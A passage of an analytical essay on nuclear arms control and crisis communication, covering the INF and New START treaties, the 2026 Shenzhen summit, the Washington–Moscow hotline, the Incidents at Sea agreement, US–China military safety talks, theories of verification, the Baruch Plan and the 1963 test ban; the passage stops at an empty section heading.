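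The documents give less support to the idea that the meetings produced personal trust, at least at first. Two days after Reykjavik, Gorbachev told the Politburo that Reagan was a primitive man with the outlook of a caveman, though he may have been protecting himself against hard-line colleagues. His aide Anatoly Chernyaev remembered that Gorbachev came away from Iceland convinced that things would work out with Reagan. Both accounts could be accurate. Gorbachev had learned that Reagan would not give up SDI and that his dislike of nuclear weapons was genuine, and he could use that knowledge whether or not he liked the man. Reykjavik had also shown that he could get the missile treaty only by separating it from SDI, and the meetings probably led to his decision to do so four months later.

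The INF Treaty's inspections also suggest that trust was limited. Reagan repeated the Russian proverb "trust, but verify" so often that Gorbachev teased him about it at the signing. Because inspectors would be stationed outside missile factories, neither government had to trust the other much to sign.

American officials also had to decide whether Gorbachev meant what he said. Bowen studied nine Soviet attempts at reassurance and compared how American policymakers interpreted them with what the Soviets intended.

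| Kind of signal | Americans judged it wrongly | Americans judged it rightly |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic arms control | Disarmament proposal of May 1955 | SALT I and SALT II |
| Troop cuts | 1956 | 1960 and 1988 |
| Easing of tension | Austrian treaty of 1955; Basic Principles of 1972 | Helsinki accords of 1975, on European borders and human rights |

The troop cuts make the most useful comparison. Khrushchev announced a cut of 1.2 million men in both 1956 and 1960, so if only the size of the sacrifice mattered, Americans should have reacted in much the same way. Bowen thinks policymakers looked instead at whether a Soviet leader was risking his own political position by crossing the military or the party elite. Gorbachev took that risk. In 1987 he gave up a new shorter-range missile that his generals wanted to keep. The chief of the general staff stepped down in the same week as Gorbachev's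 speech to the United Nations.

In the table, Americans misjudged all three signals from 1955 and 1956 but only one of the six that came later. Khrushchev had visited the United States in 1959, and spy planes and then satellites had begun to show what Soviet forces were doing. Practice and better information may explain the improvement as well as Bowen's theory does, and nine chosen cases can't separate the two explanations.

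On the evidence as a whole, Gorbachev deserves the largest share of the credit for the treaty. American missiles and Soviet poverty made a deal attractive to him, but two leaders before him had refused one under similar pressure. The meetings mattered because by 1985 the Soviet Union had a leader who could use what he learned from them.

### After New START

The INF Treaty lasted until August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. That left New START, signed in 2010, as the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear forces. It allowed each side 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers (Sasipornkarn, 2026). Russia suspended its part in the treaty in February 2023, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia (2026), but kept to the limits.

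In September 2025 Vladimir Putin proposed that both sides observe those limits informally for another year. Donald Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that Trump wanted a new and better treaty instead. American officials wanted it to cover Russia's short-range nuclear weapons and address China's growing arsenal. China refused to take part, saying the two largest nuclear powers should cut first. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that his country would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did, but neither side now has inspectors to confirm this.

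The old argument over whether to build up arms before negotiating has returned. Washington turned down a modest arrangement in the hope of a better one, and one American official said the United States could deploy more forces in the meantime. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START, warned the Senate that Russia might be able to add warheads to its missiles faster than the United States could. If she is right, delay will again weaken the side that waits.

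American and Russian officers agreed in Abu Dhabi in February to restore high-level military talks, which had stopped in 2021. The US military's European Command welcomed this as a contribution to peace, "which can only be achieved through strength", as Sasipornkarn reports. On arms control, however, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant in August that no dialogue was under way and that Moscow saw no point in offering new initiatives (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). The Kremlin's spokesman said in September that talks were long overdue, according to The News International's *Are Russia-US arms talks heading for a restart?* (2026). But three weeks later Moscow saw no conditions for resuming them, the newspaper Vedomosti reported in *Рябков* (2026).

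On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen, the first summit of its kind. They repeated the Geneva sentence about nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) that they gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks. Croucher (2026) points out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that the Shenzhen declaration mentioned no current war, whereas even the statement from the 1987 Washington summit named the war in Afghanistan.

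The two governments that issued the Geneva sentence in 1985 already had negotiators at work, but no negotiations were under way in 2026. The day after Shenzhen, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or with China as well (Kommersant's *Рябков*, 2026). Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, an American group that favours disarmament, confirmed in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that negotiations had not begun in any format. He added that the five official nuclear powers had been holding a dialogue of this sort since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament.

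One hint of movement came before the summit, when Xi restated China's usual positions on disarmament but left out its demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it would negotiate, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). That same morning, however, Trump told Fox News that the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons in exchange for a halt to their build-up, which he said would be hard for him.

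## Hotlines and military safety agreements in use

At Shenzhen the three presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but named no practical steps. Rival governments have been taking such steps since 1963. Diplomats call them confidence-building measures, which lower the risk of misreading without limiting weapons. They include hotlines and safety agreements that set rules for ships and aircraft when they meet.

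### The hotline

After the slow exchange of letters in the Cuban missile crisis, the American and Soviet governments wanted a faster link. Their negotiators signed a memorandum in Geneva on 20 June 1963 to set one up, and it opened on 30 August. It was a pair of teleprinter circuits, though films usually show it as a red telephone. The main circuit ran by cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. The American terminal was in the Pentagon.

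Each government wrote its hotline messages in its own language. The United States sent teleprinters with the Latin alphabet to Moscow, and the Soviet Union sent Cyrillic ones to Washington, so the recipient's translators could work from the exact words. The machines scrambled every message with random characters from a punched tape used only once. Each embassy delivered matching tapes to its host government. Nobody can break this method without a copy of the tape, and it allowed the two governments to communicate without showing each other the cipher machines they used for their own secrets.

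The designers chose text because a leader on the telephone has to answer at once, through an interpreter, and may read too much into a tone of voice. A written message leaves a record and gives the reader time to consult advisers. Operators tested the line every hour with apolitical passages, many from literature. The cable was vulnerable, and a Finnish farmer once cut it with a plough. In 1971 the two governments agreed to add satellite circuits.

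### What leaders used it for

On 5 June 1967, the first day of the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin sent the first crisis message over the hotline. He and Lyndon Johnson exchanged about twenty messages in six days.

The most useful message was probably one that Johnson sent on 8 June. Israeli forces had attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship off the Sinai coast, and killed 34 of its crew. Johnson sent carrier aircraft towards the ship and told Kosygin why. Soviet or Egyptian officers who saw the aircraft on radar might otherwise have thought that the United States was joining the war. Kosygin passed the explanation on to Egypt. According to bargaining theory, words work best when both sides want the message understood correctly, as they did here.

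Two days later Israeli troops were advancing in Syria, and Kosygin warned that unless they stopped within hours the Soviet Union would take necessary actions, "including military". Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, who was then in Washington, checked the Russian text to confirm that it included the word "military", which he could not have done with a telephone call. Johnson replied that he was pressing Israel to stop. He also moved the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria, which the Soviet ships following it were bound to notice, but he did not mention this in his reply. The fighting ended that day. It is hard to say how much the exchange contributed, because Israel had by then taken the Golan Heights and had its own reasons to accept a ceasefire.

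The hotline mattered less in the war of October 1973. On 23 October Brezhnev used it to complain that Israel had broken a ceasefire, and Nixon replied that the United States would take responsibility for stopping the Israeli operations. The next night Brezhnev proposed that American and Soviet troops enforce the ceasefire together, and warned that he might otherwise act alone. He sent this far more dangerous message through his ambassador, Dobrynin, who read it to Kissinger over an ordinary telephone. Nixon's advisers put American forces around the world on higher alert before they answered. Moscow did not match the alert and dropped its proposal to send troops. The two governments already had a quick and trusted channel in Dobrynin, and the content of the message was the reason for Washington's fear.

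Leaders can also make false statements on a direct line. When Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter protested over the hotline. Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited them, although Soviet forces had just killed its leader. The reply damaged Brezhnev's credibility with Carter, as Sartori's theory of reputation would predict, but that damage did not limit the invasion.

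### Rules for ships that follow each other

In the 1960s Soviet ships and aircraft began to follow American fleets closely, and the Americans did the same to them. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships twice in two days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber flew low past the carrier *Essex* and then crashed in the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew.

The United States proposed talks on incidents at sea in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). That month a Soviet destroyer collided with the British carrier *Ark Royal* in the Mediterranean, and two Soviet sailors died. The talks took only two sessions of nine days each. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes the speed to the naval staffs, who kept the discussion practical and out of politics. The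 navies' leaders signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, during Nixon's summit with Brezhnev.

| Article | Subject | What the agreement requires |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Existing law | Captains follow the international rules for preventing collisions |
| 3 | Distance | Ships stay well clear of each other, and ships carrying out surveillance keep far enough away not to endanger or "embarrass" the ships they are watching |
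| 3 | Formations | Ships do not disrupt the other side's formations, and formations do not manoeuvre through busy shipping lanes |
| 3 | Signals | Ships in sight of each other use flags, lights and sound to show what they are about to do |
| 3 | Banned acts by ships | No aiming guns, missiles or torpedo tubes at a passing ship, throwing objects towards it or shining searchlights at its bridge |
| 4 | Banned acts by aircraft | No mock attacks, aerobatics over ships or dropping of dangerous objects near them |
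| 5 | Flying | Ships signal before they launch or land aircraft, and aircraft show lights at night where feasible |
| 6 | Warnings | Each side announces dangerous activities three to five days ahead |
| 7 | Reports | The navies exchange information about incidents through their attachés |
| 9 | Review | The two sides meet every year |

Raynova (2016), in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, reproduces the main clauses on distance, none of which gives a figure in metres. The Soviet side wanted fixed distances and the American side did not, so Article 10 referred the question to a committee, which never agreed on any distances. A fixed distance would have been easier to enforce, but captains would also have known exactly how close they could come without breaking the rules. A 1973 protocol extended some of the protection to merchant ships.

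### Did the agreement reduce incidents?

The best-known study, Sean Lynn-Jones's *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985), reports more than 100 serious incidents a year in the late 1960s and about 40 potentially dangerous ones in the year to June 1983. "Serious" and "potentially dangerous" may not cover the same incidents, and both figures come from the American side, so they are better evidence of a decline than of its size.

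Other things changed besides the agreement. Relations improved in the early 1970s, and captains on both sides had gained experience of operating close together. The US Navy also shrank from more than 900 ships in 1968 to a little over 500 in 1980. But Soviet ships spent more time far from home in the 1970s, which should have produced more encounters.

If détente had caused the whole decline in incidents, they should have returned to their old level by 1982–83, when relations after the invasion of Afghanistan were about as bad as they had been in the late 1960s. The agreement therefore probably caused a good part of the decline.

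The annual review seems to have made the IncSea agreement work. In April 1980 the landing ship *Harlan County* was watching Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea, and the Americans complained of eight violations in about two weeks. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, says the Navy considered postponing that year's meeting in Moscow, only weeks away. A Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the meeting existed to deal with violations, and that the Soviets might treat a postponement as a breach and demand a new negotiation. The delegation went but refused the lavish social programme. Some Soviet officers were offended and pointed out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

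John Lehman, Reagan's navy secretary and a sceptic of arms control, said in 1983 that the agreement had "worked very well". When a kind of harassment became a pattern, he said, the Americans raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped". The Americans also changed their own procedures after the Soviets complained about how American fighters joined up with Soviet bombers, he added. Each side stood to gain from the other's compliance and knew it would meet the same admirals again the following year.

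The agreement did not require submerged submarines to keep clear of ships, and in March 1984 the carrier *Kitty Hawk* struck a Soviet submarine that was surfacing in the dark. It also did not cover territorial waters. In February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped the American ships *Yorktown* and *Caron* in Black Sea waters that Moscow claimed. The Americans were there to assert a right of passage that the Soviets meant to deny, and the two governments settled this legal dispute in a separate statement in 1989.

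A safety rule can also do little when a government wants to alarm the other side. On 12 April 2016, two Russian attack aircraft flew low and close to the destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Yet the Russian deputy foreign minister, Ryabkov, said the following year that there was room to update the 1972 agreement. The two navies still held their consultations in Moscow in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). Other countries evidently thought the model worth copying. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO members, including the United States, that signed such agreements with Moscow.

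### The United States and China

Washington and Beijing began later and more cautiously. In October 1994 aircraft from the *Kitty Hawk* tracked a Chinese submarine in the Yellow Sea for three days, and China sent up fighters. In January 1998 the two defence ministries signed an agreement on "Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety" (as recorded by FAS). It set up meetings but contained no rules for ships or aircraft.

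On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft about 70 miles from the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan without permission. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who knew many senior Chinese officers, but they did not take his calls. About twelve hours passed before a senior official met him. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, later said that in very difficult moments it was sometimes "hard to get the Chinese to answer the phone".

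Chinese leaders may still have been deciding whom to blame, which would have left any official who answered the phone with nothing safe to say. China held the 24 crew members for eleven days, until Prueher delivered a letter in which the United States said it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the landing. The maritime agreement was useful only afterwards, when the two sides held a special meeting under it in September to discuss how to avoid another collision.

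More dangerous encounters eventually led China and the United States to agree on written rules. In December 2013 a Chinese ship stopped in front of the American cruiser *Cowpens* and forced it to turn sharply. In November 2014 the two defence ministries agreed on rules for encounters at sea, and in 2015 they added an annex for aircraft. Like those of 1972, the rules tell crews to keep a safe distance, announce their manoeuvres and avoid mock attacks. They also discourage rude language over the radio. But they are not legally binding, and they do not cover the coast guard or the maritime militia, which China often uses to press its claims in the South China Sea.

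In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. American officials reported a marked drop after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in California that November. The same rules applied before and after the meeting, so the rules cannot explain the drop. Chinese pilots were presumably following orders in both periods.

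Political quarrels have also interrupted the meetings at which officers were supposed to discuss such incidents, and both governments have been responsible.

| Start | Who stopped contacts | What stopped, and why | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2001 | United States | Most military exchanges, after the EP-3 collision | High-level defence talks resumed in December 2002 |
| January 2010 | China | Most military exchanges, after an American arms sale to Taiwan | Talks resumed late that year |
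| August 2022 | China | Talks between regional commanders, defence policy talks and maritime safety meetings, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan | Talks resumed in stages between January and September 2024 |
| November 2024 | China | One meeting between defence ministers, after another arms sale to Taiwan | The ministers met in Malaysia in October 2025 |

The 2022 break was still in force when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina on 4 February 2023. Lloyd Austin, the American defence secretary, asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart the same day. China refused, and later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere. The refusal did little immediate harm because the balloon was already in the sea, but it would have mattered more after a collision between two warships near Taiwan.

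Contacts resumed after the California summit. In *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, Robertson (2024) called the cancelled meeting of November 2024 the first breakdown in a year. The two militaries still held a maritime safety meeting that month, so this interruption was much narrower than the one in 2022.

### The memorandum of September 2026

After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The Chinese statement gave few details, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) noted. In the same article, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, said the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make the new stability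 depend less on the two presidents. The summit also produced the agreement on a channel for AI incidents.

American and Chinese military officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. They discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate, according to the American statement relayed in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). China's defence ministry said the talks concerned how to carry out the presidents' consensus and avoid misjudgment. The head of the Chinese delegation was a senior colonel, too junior to commit his government to much in a crisis. Although the American statement calls the group annual, this was only its fourth meeting since the first in 2020.

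Neither government had announced a signature by early December. The Russian magazine Profil, citing the South China Morning Post, reported on 15 November that the two sides hoped to reach agreement before the Shenzhen summit, but that divisions within the American administration were slowing the talks. If so, China was not the only obstacle this time. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), published the day after the 19 November summit, reviews the year's military contacts and mentions no signed memorandum.

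The older agreement, from 1998, was at least in use. Officers met under it in Hawaii in May and again in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, where they reviewed how both sides had followed the encounter rules and chose topics for 2027. The American and Soviet navies did roughly the same every year. Because 2026 has been an unusually friendly year, it is not yet clear whether the meetings would survive another dispute over Taiwan.

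### Why similar rules produced different results

The Soviet and American navies followed each other across the world's oceans, and both risked losing ships and crews. A rule that protected an American carrier from Soviet destroyers also protected Soviet bombers from American fighters. Surveillance between the United States and China has been much more one-sided. American ships and aircraft regularly operate near the Chinese coast, while until recently Chinese forces seldom came near American territory.

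China also says foreign militaries may not spy on it within 200 nautical miles of its shore, where the law of the sea gives it control over fishing and minerals. The United States says foreign militaries have the same freedom there as on the high seas. Chinese officials have therefore argued that safety rules mainly make close surveillance less risky for the United States. In June 2023 China's defence minister, Li Shangfu, told a conference in Singapore that the best way to prevent incidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away from China's waters and airspace.

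A safety agreement can encourage surveillance flights by making collisions less likely. Suppose, for illustration, that a flight is worth 10 to Washington and a collision would mean a loss of 400. If each flight has a 3 per cent chance of a collision, the expected loss is 12, so the flight is not worth making. If an agreement reduces the chance to 1 per cent, the expected loss falls to 4 and Washington sends the aircraft. A government that minds the flights more than the accidents would therefore be right to refuse the agreement.

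The argument is coherent, but events have not supported it. The United States resumed surveillance flights off China about five weeks after the EP-3 collision and continued them during the two years in which the Pentagon counted risky intercepts. If danger does not keep the Americans away, China gains nothing by preserving it and may lose another pilot. Chinese leaders may still value the danger as a way to show resolve, or hope that it will eventually deter the flights.

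Some Americans have also opposed a closer copy of the 1972 agreement. Pedrozo (2012), who had served as legal adviser in investigations under the 1998 agreement, argued that China was not a naval equal as the Soviet Union had been, and that it would use such a treaty to press its claims against American operations. The first part of this argument is weaker now that China has the world's largest navy by number of ships and its vessels have appeared off Alaska and Guam. As more Chinese ships operate far from home, Chinese admirals will have more to gain from rules that also restrain the Americans.

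Moscow and Washington mostly left the naval reviews to naval officers, even when they punished each other in other ways. Beijing, by contrast, has treated military talks as a favour it can withdraw to express anger, so the channel is likely to be closed when a crisis begins.

### The price of a meeting

If China can withhold talks, the United States may be tempted to make concessions to get them. Mike Gallagher, a Republican who chaired the House committee on competition with China, called the Biden administration's efforts to restore contact "zombie engagement", the revival of a policy he thought had already failed. He complained that Washington delayed needed measures for the sake of meetings that changed nothing. In May 2023 Reuters reported that the State Department had held back human rights sanctions and export controls after the balloon incident to limit the damage to relations.

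Gallagher and Matt Pottinger, who had been Trump's deputy national security adviser, developed the argument in *No Substitute for Victory* (2024). They thought the United States should aim to win its competition with China, as they believed Reagan had won his with the Soviet Union, and accept more friction. Aaron Friedberg, a political scientist at Princeton, covered a longer history in *Getting China Wrong* (2022). By his account, Western governments expected trade and diplomacy to make China more liberal and more content with the existing order, but the Communist Party resisted both changes and used the benefits of trade and diplomacy to grow stronger.

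Alastair Iain Johnston of Harvard had already disputed this history in *The Failures of the "Failure of Engagement" with China* (2019). He argued that critics judge the policy by aims its makers rarely held. Most officials hoped mainly to influence China's behaviour abroad and bring it into international institutions, and they succeeded in several respects. China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1996 and later tightened its controls on missile exports. *Engaging China* (2021), a collection edited by Anne Thurston, also describes many practical gains in science, public health and education.

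Johnston is right that democracy was rarely the stated test of success, but American presidents did encourage hope for it. When Bill Clinton asked Congress for normal trade with China in 2000, he said joining the World Trade Organization would bring China more freedom. Friedberg's case is stronger on trade, which helped pay for China's military build-up, than on arms control, where China accepted limits that suited the United States.

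Most of this dispute concerns a policy far broader than safety talks. A phone call between two generals does not transfer technology or open a market, so the critics' point applies to such talks only when Washington gives something up to get them. The record on that is mixed. The delayed sanctions support Gallagher, but Washington refused to lift its personal sanctions on Li Shangfu, which Beijing had made an obstacle to a meeting with Austin. China dismissed Li in October 2023 for reasons of its own, and the military talks resumed without Washington lifting those sanctions.

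The American delegation to Moscow in 1980 still attended the review but skipped the excursions to show displeasure. Under Reagan the meetings continued with less entertainment, in what Winkler calls a "saltines and seltzer" format. Visiting Soviet officers had toured New York and Newport in 1979, but in 1981 they were taken to the Smithsonian and a hardware store in Virginia.

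## Agreements on dangerous technologies, from the atomic bomb to cyber theft

Limits on a technology are harder to check than naval rules. A captain whose ship nearly collided with a rival's knew at once that someone had broken the rules, but a country can build a banned weapon in a factory that foreigners never see. Its rival will want to inspect the factory, though even a government that means to keep the agreement may have good reasons to refuse.

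### Too little inspection or too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) applies Fearon's question about war to weapons. Arming costs both sides money, so there should usually be a deal that saves them the expense and leaves their relative strength unchanged. Fear of cheating is the common explanation for why they don't make one, though a state can prove that it isn't cheating by allowing inspections. Coe and Vaynman think states hesitate to do so because inspectors can learn more than whether a state is complying. A team that visits a base to check for banned missiles may also learn how to attack it.

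An agreement therefore needs enough inspection to make cheating not worth the risk, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather use what it learns to fight a war or pursue an arms race than keep the agreement.

Suppose A and B agree not to build a new missile, and the agreement is worth 20 to each. If B cheats and A doesn't notice, B gets 50. If A catches B, the agreement ends and B gets nothing. B will comply as long as the chance of detection is above 60 per cent, because cheating is then worth less than 20 on average. Now suppose that perfect inspection would reveal so much about B's defences that A could get 40 by breaking the agreement and exploiting them, and that less thorough inspection would give A proportionally less. A will keep the agreement only if the chance of detection is below 50 per cent, so no level of inspection works for both. If perfect inspection were worth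 only 25 to A, any level between 60 and 80 per cent would work. If A's own satellites could detect cheating more than 60 per cent of the time, B would not have to admit inspectors.

If inspections could detect cheating without revealing anything else, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, and neither would need to trust the other.

How easily an agreement can be checked also depends on what it limits. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on making fissile material, the explosive core of an atomic bomb, with a ban on turning that material into weapons. The first is easier to check because reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and slow. But a country could quickly assemble a weapon at any of many military bases and pass off the work as testing of ordinary explosives. To check the second ban, inspectors would have to visit the places where a country keeps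 its other secrets. Similarly, a limit of a hundred bombs is easier to check than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs matter much less when a rival already has a hundred.

The great powers' naval agreements between the world wars fit the theory well. Battleships took years to build in open yards, where spies and newspapers could count them, so the Washington and London treaties needed no inspectors. Armies and air forces depended on conscripts and on factories that also made civilian aircraft, so a limit on them would have required inspections. Britain refused inspections because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had seen the shortage, it might have stopped believing in Britain's promise to protect it from Germany. Real strength could therefore make an agreement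 easier, since a state that is weaker than it looks has more to lose from openness.

Iraq had suspended its work on weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing United Nations inspectors, mostly by keeping them away from Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that protected him. That office had also hidden the weapons programmes, so inspectors had good reason to visit it. But the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Senior American officials took the obstruction as proof that he had something to hide. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened if inspections had not also threatened Saddam's security. The evidence isn't strong enough to establish that, since some American officials wanted Saddam gone whatever he was building.

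They suggest that agreements should be easier with a neutral inspector that both sides trust, better remote monitoring, and more open societies. The Iraqi case shows how hard it is to find such an inspector.

### When a weapon looks like a product

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), examine why states have limited some technologies and not others. Nearly all have civilian uses, so that alone cannot explain the difference. They consider how easily an outsider can tell the military version from the civilian one, and how widely the technology is used in the armed forces and the economy. A military version that looks civilian takes closer inspection to find. Close inspection is more dangerous when the technology is widely used, because inspectors could also see many other things.

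To verify a ban on armed drones, inspectors would need to enter factories that make crop-spraying drones and examine the designs, because those factories could also make armed ones. The inspectors would see parts that the country uses in its unarmed military drones, and perhaps trade secrets. Inspectors at a uranium enrichment plant also have to look closely, since the same machines can produce fuel for power stations and material for bombs. But they learn little about tanks or aircraft, so governments have been willing to let them in.

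| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since about 1970: the easiest to limit | Warships and combat aircraft: agreements with no inspections or restricted ones |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear material: agreements with close inspection | Drones, cyber weapons, biotechnology, and satellites since about 1970: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe rated 24 military technologies in this way, and satellites are their best evidence because the technology changed category. In 1967 the superpowers banned nuclear weapons in orbit without inspections, since American intelligence could tell a scientific satellite from a bomb. By 1978, when they discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted the Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans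 refused but could not show how anyone would verify that it was harmless. Two more attempts in the 1980s also failed.

The ratings involve judgement, and Vaynman and Volpe made them knowing which negotiations had succeeded. Their scheme also leaves out how much governments wanted an agreement. It is more useful for identifying what will cause difficulty than for forecasting. For technologies in the worst category, they suggest limiting what states do rather than what they own, as the naval agreements did.

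### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it had fewer than twenty even a year later. Many people expected an arms race that would end with cities destroyed. A committee under Dean Acheson, then the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, asked the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants to design a system of control (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*).

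Their report, published in March, assumed that inspectors alone could never be enough. It proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Any national enrichment plant would then have been a violation, and an illegal plant is much easier to spot than the secret misuse of a legal one. The authority would also have spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would hold most of them if the system collapsed. According to a history published by OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, the report did not mention punishment, to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union.

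Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June. He began, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Baruch wanted punishment for violators to be certain, with no Security Council veto to protect them. His plan would start with a survey of Soviet uranium, and the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this order as a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have stopped partway after giving up very little.

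Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that all countries ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months. His plan kept the veto and left each country to punish its own offenders. The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted the other to take the main risk first. An earlier State Department plan would have let one stage begin before the previous one was complete, but Baruch did not adopt it. In the final vote in the UN's atomic commission that December, ten countries supported Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked the plan.

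A better plan would probably not have succeeded. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, David Holloway uses Stalin's cables to show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely. In October 1946 Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser, warned Molotov that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject all inspection. Within weeks Stalin had approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, but Holloway doubts that Stalin or Molotov thought an agreement possible or desirable. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

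Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure of the talks "overdetermined", since mistrust and conflicting interests around the world would probably have prevented an agreement anyway. It is therefore hard to say how much the American monopoly mattered, but it clearly did not produce an agreement. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, had hoped the bomb would help him in negotiations with Moscow and found that it didn't, which was one reason he turned to international control. The monopoly gave Stalin a strong motive to catch up, and Washington little reason to offer him better terms while he was behind. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

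### A test ban that each side could check from home

By the late 1950s, fallout from nuclear tests was turning up in milk and in children's teeth, and no country could keep out another's fallout. In July 1958 scientists from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva to work out how to detect secret tests. After seven weeks they agreed on a network of about 170 land stations and ten ships. It would identify most explosions of five kilotons or more, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Inspectors would visit the sites of tremors that the network could not identify.

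Negotiations for a complete ban began that October, and the three nuclear powers stopped testing while they talked. Then new American measurements suggested that earthquakes would be much harder to tell from explosions than the scientists in Geneva had thought. Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, calculated that a country could muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. Washington therefore wanted more inspections, which Moscow resisted. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 with a series that included the largest bomb ever exploded. In the winter of 1962–63 Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year. The Americans asked for eight to ten, and later seven.

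Coe and Vaynman's theory makes sense of a gap that looks absurdly small. The Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles around 1960, and inspectors travelling across the country might have discovered how few there were and where they were. American analysts concluded in 1963 that Moscow mainly feared revealing information about targets.

In July 1963 the negotiators dropped the proposed ban on underground tests and finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty in only ten days. It forbade tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect them with its own aircraft, instruments and satellites, so neither had to admit inspectors. The superpowers kept to the treaty, apart from some underground tests that leaked radioactive material across borders. Fallout declined, although France and China refused to sign and went on testing in the air for years. The arms race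 hardly slowed, and both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before. Kennedy had to promise his military chiefs an active underground testing programme to win their support for the treaty.

The Geneva conference gave both governments a common account of what instruments could detect, which later negotiators used even when they disputed the details, but it did not make the two sides willing to agree. Eisenhower proposed a ban on atmospheric tests alone in April 1959, and Kennedy made similar offers in 1961 and 1962. Khrushchev rejected them all. Verification methods changed little between his last refusal and his eventual acceptance, but the Cuban missile crisis and the open break with China both happened in that time. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues more generally that both sides have to be open to a deal before it is worth asking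 how to enforce one.

The United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union in 1963, and some American supporters of that year's Limited Test Ban Treaty hoped it would preserve their lead. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) argues that governments have often pursued disarmament, stability and advantage in the same agreement. Combining these aims helps a president win over hawks, but a rival that hears the argument about advantage may wonder why it should sign.

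### Teaching a rival to lock up its weapons

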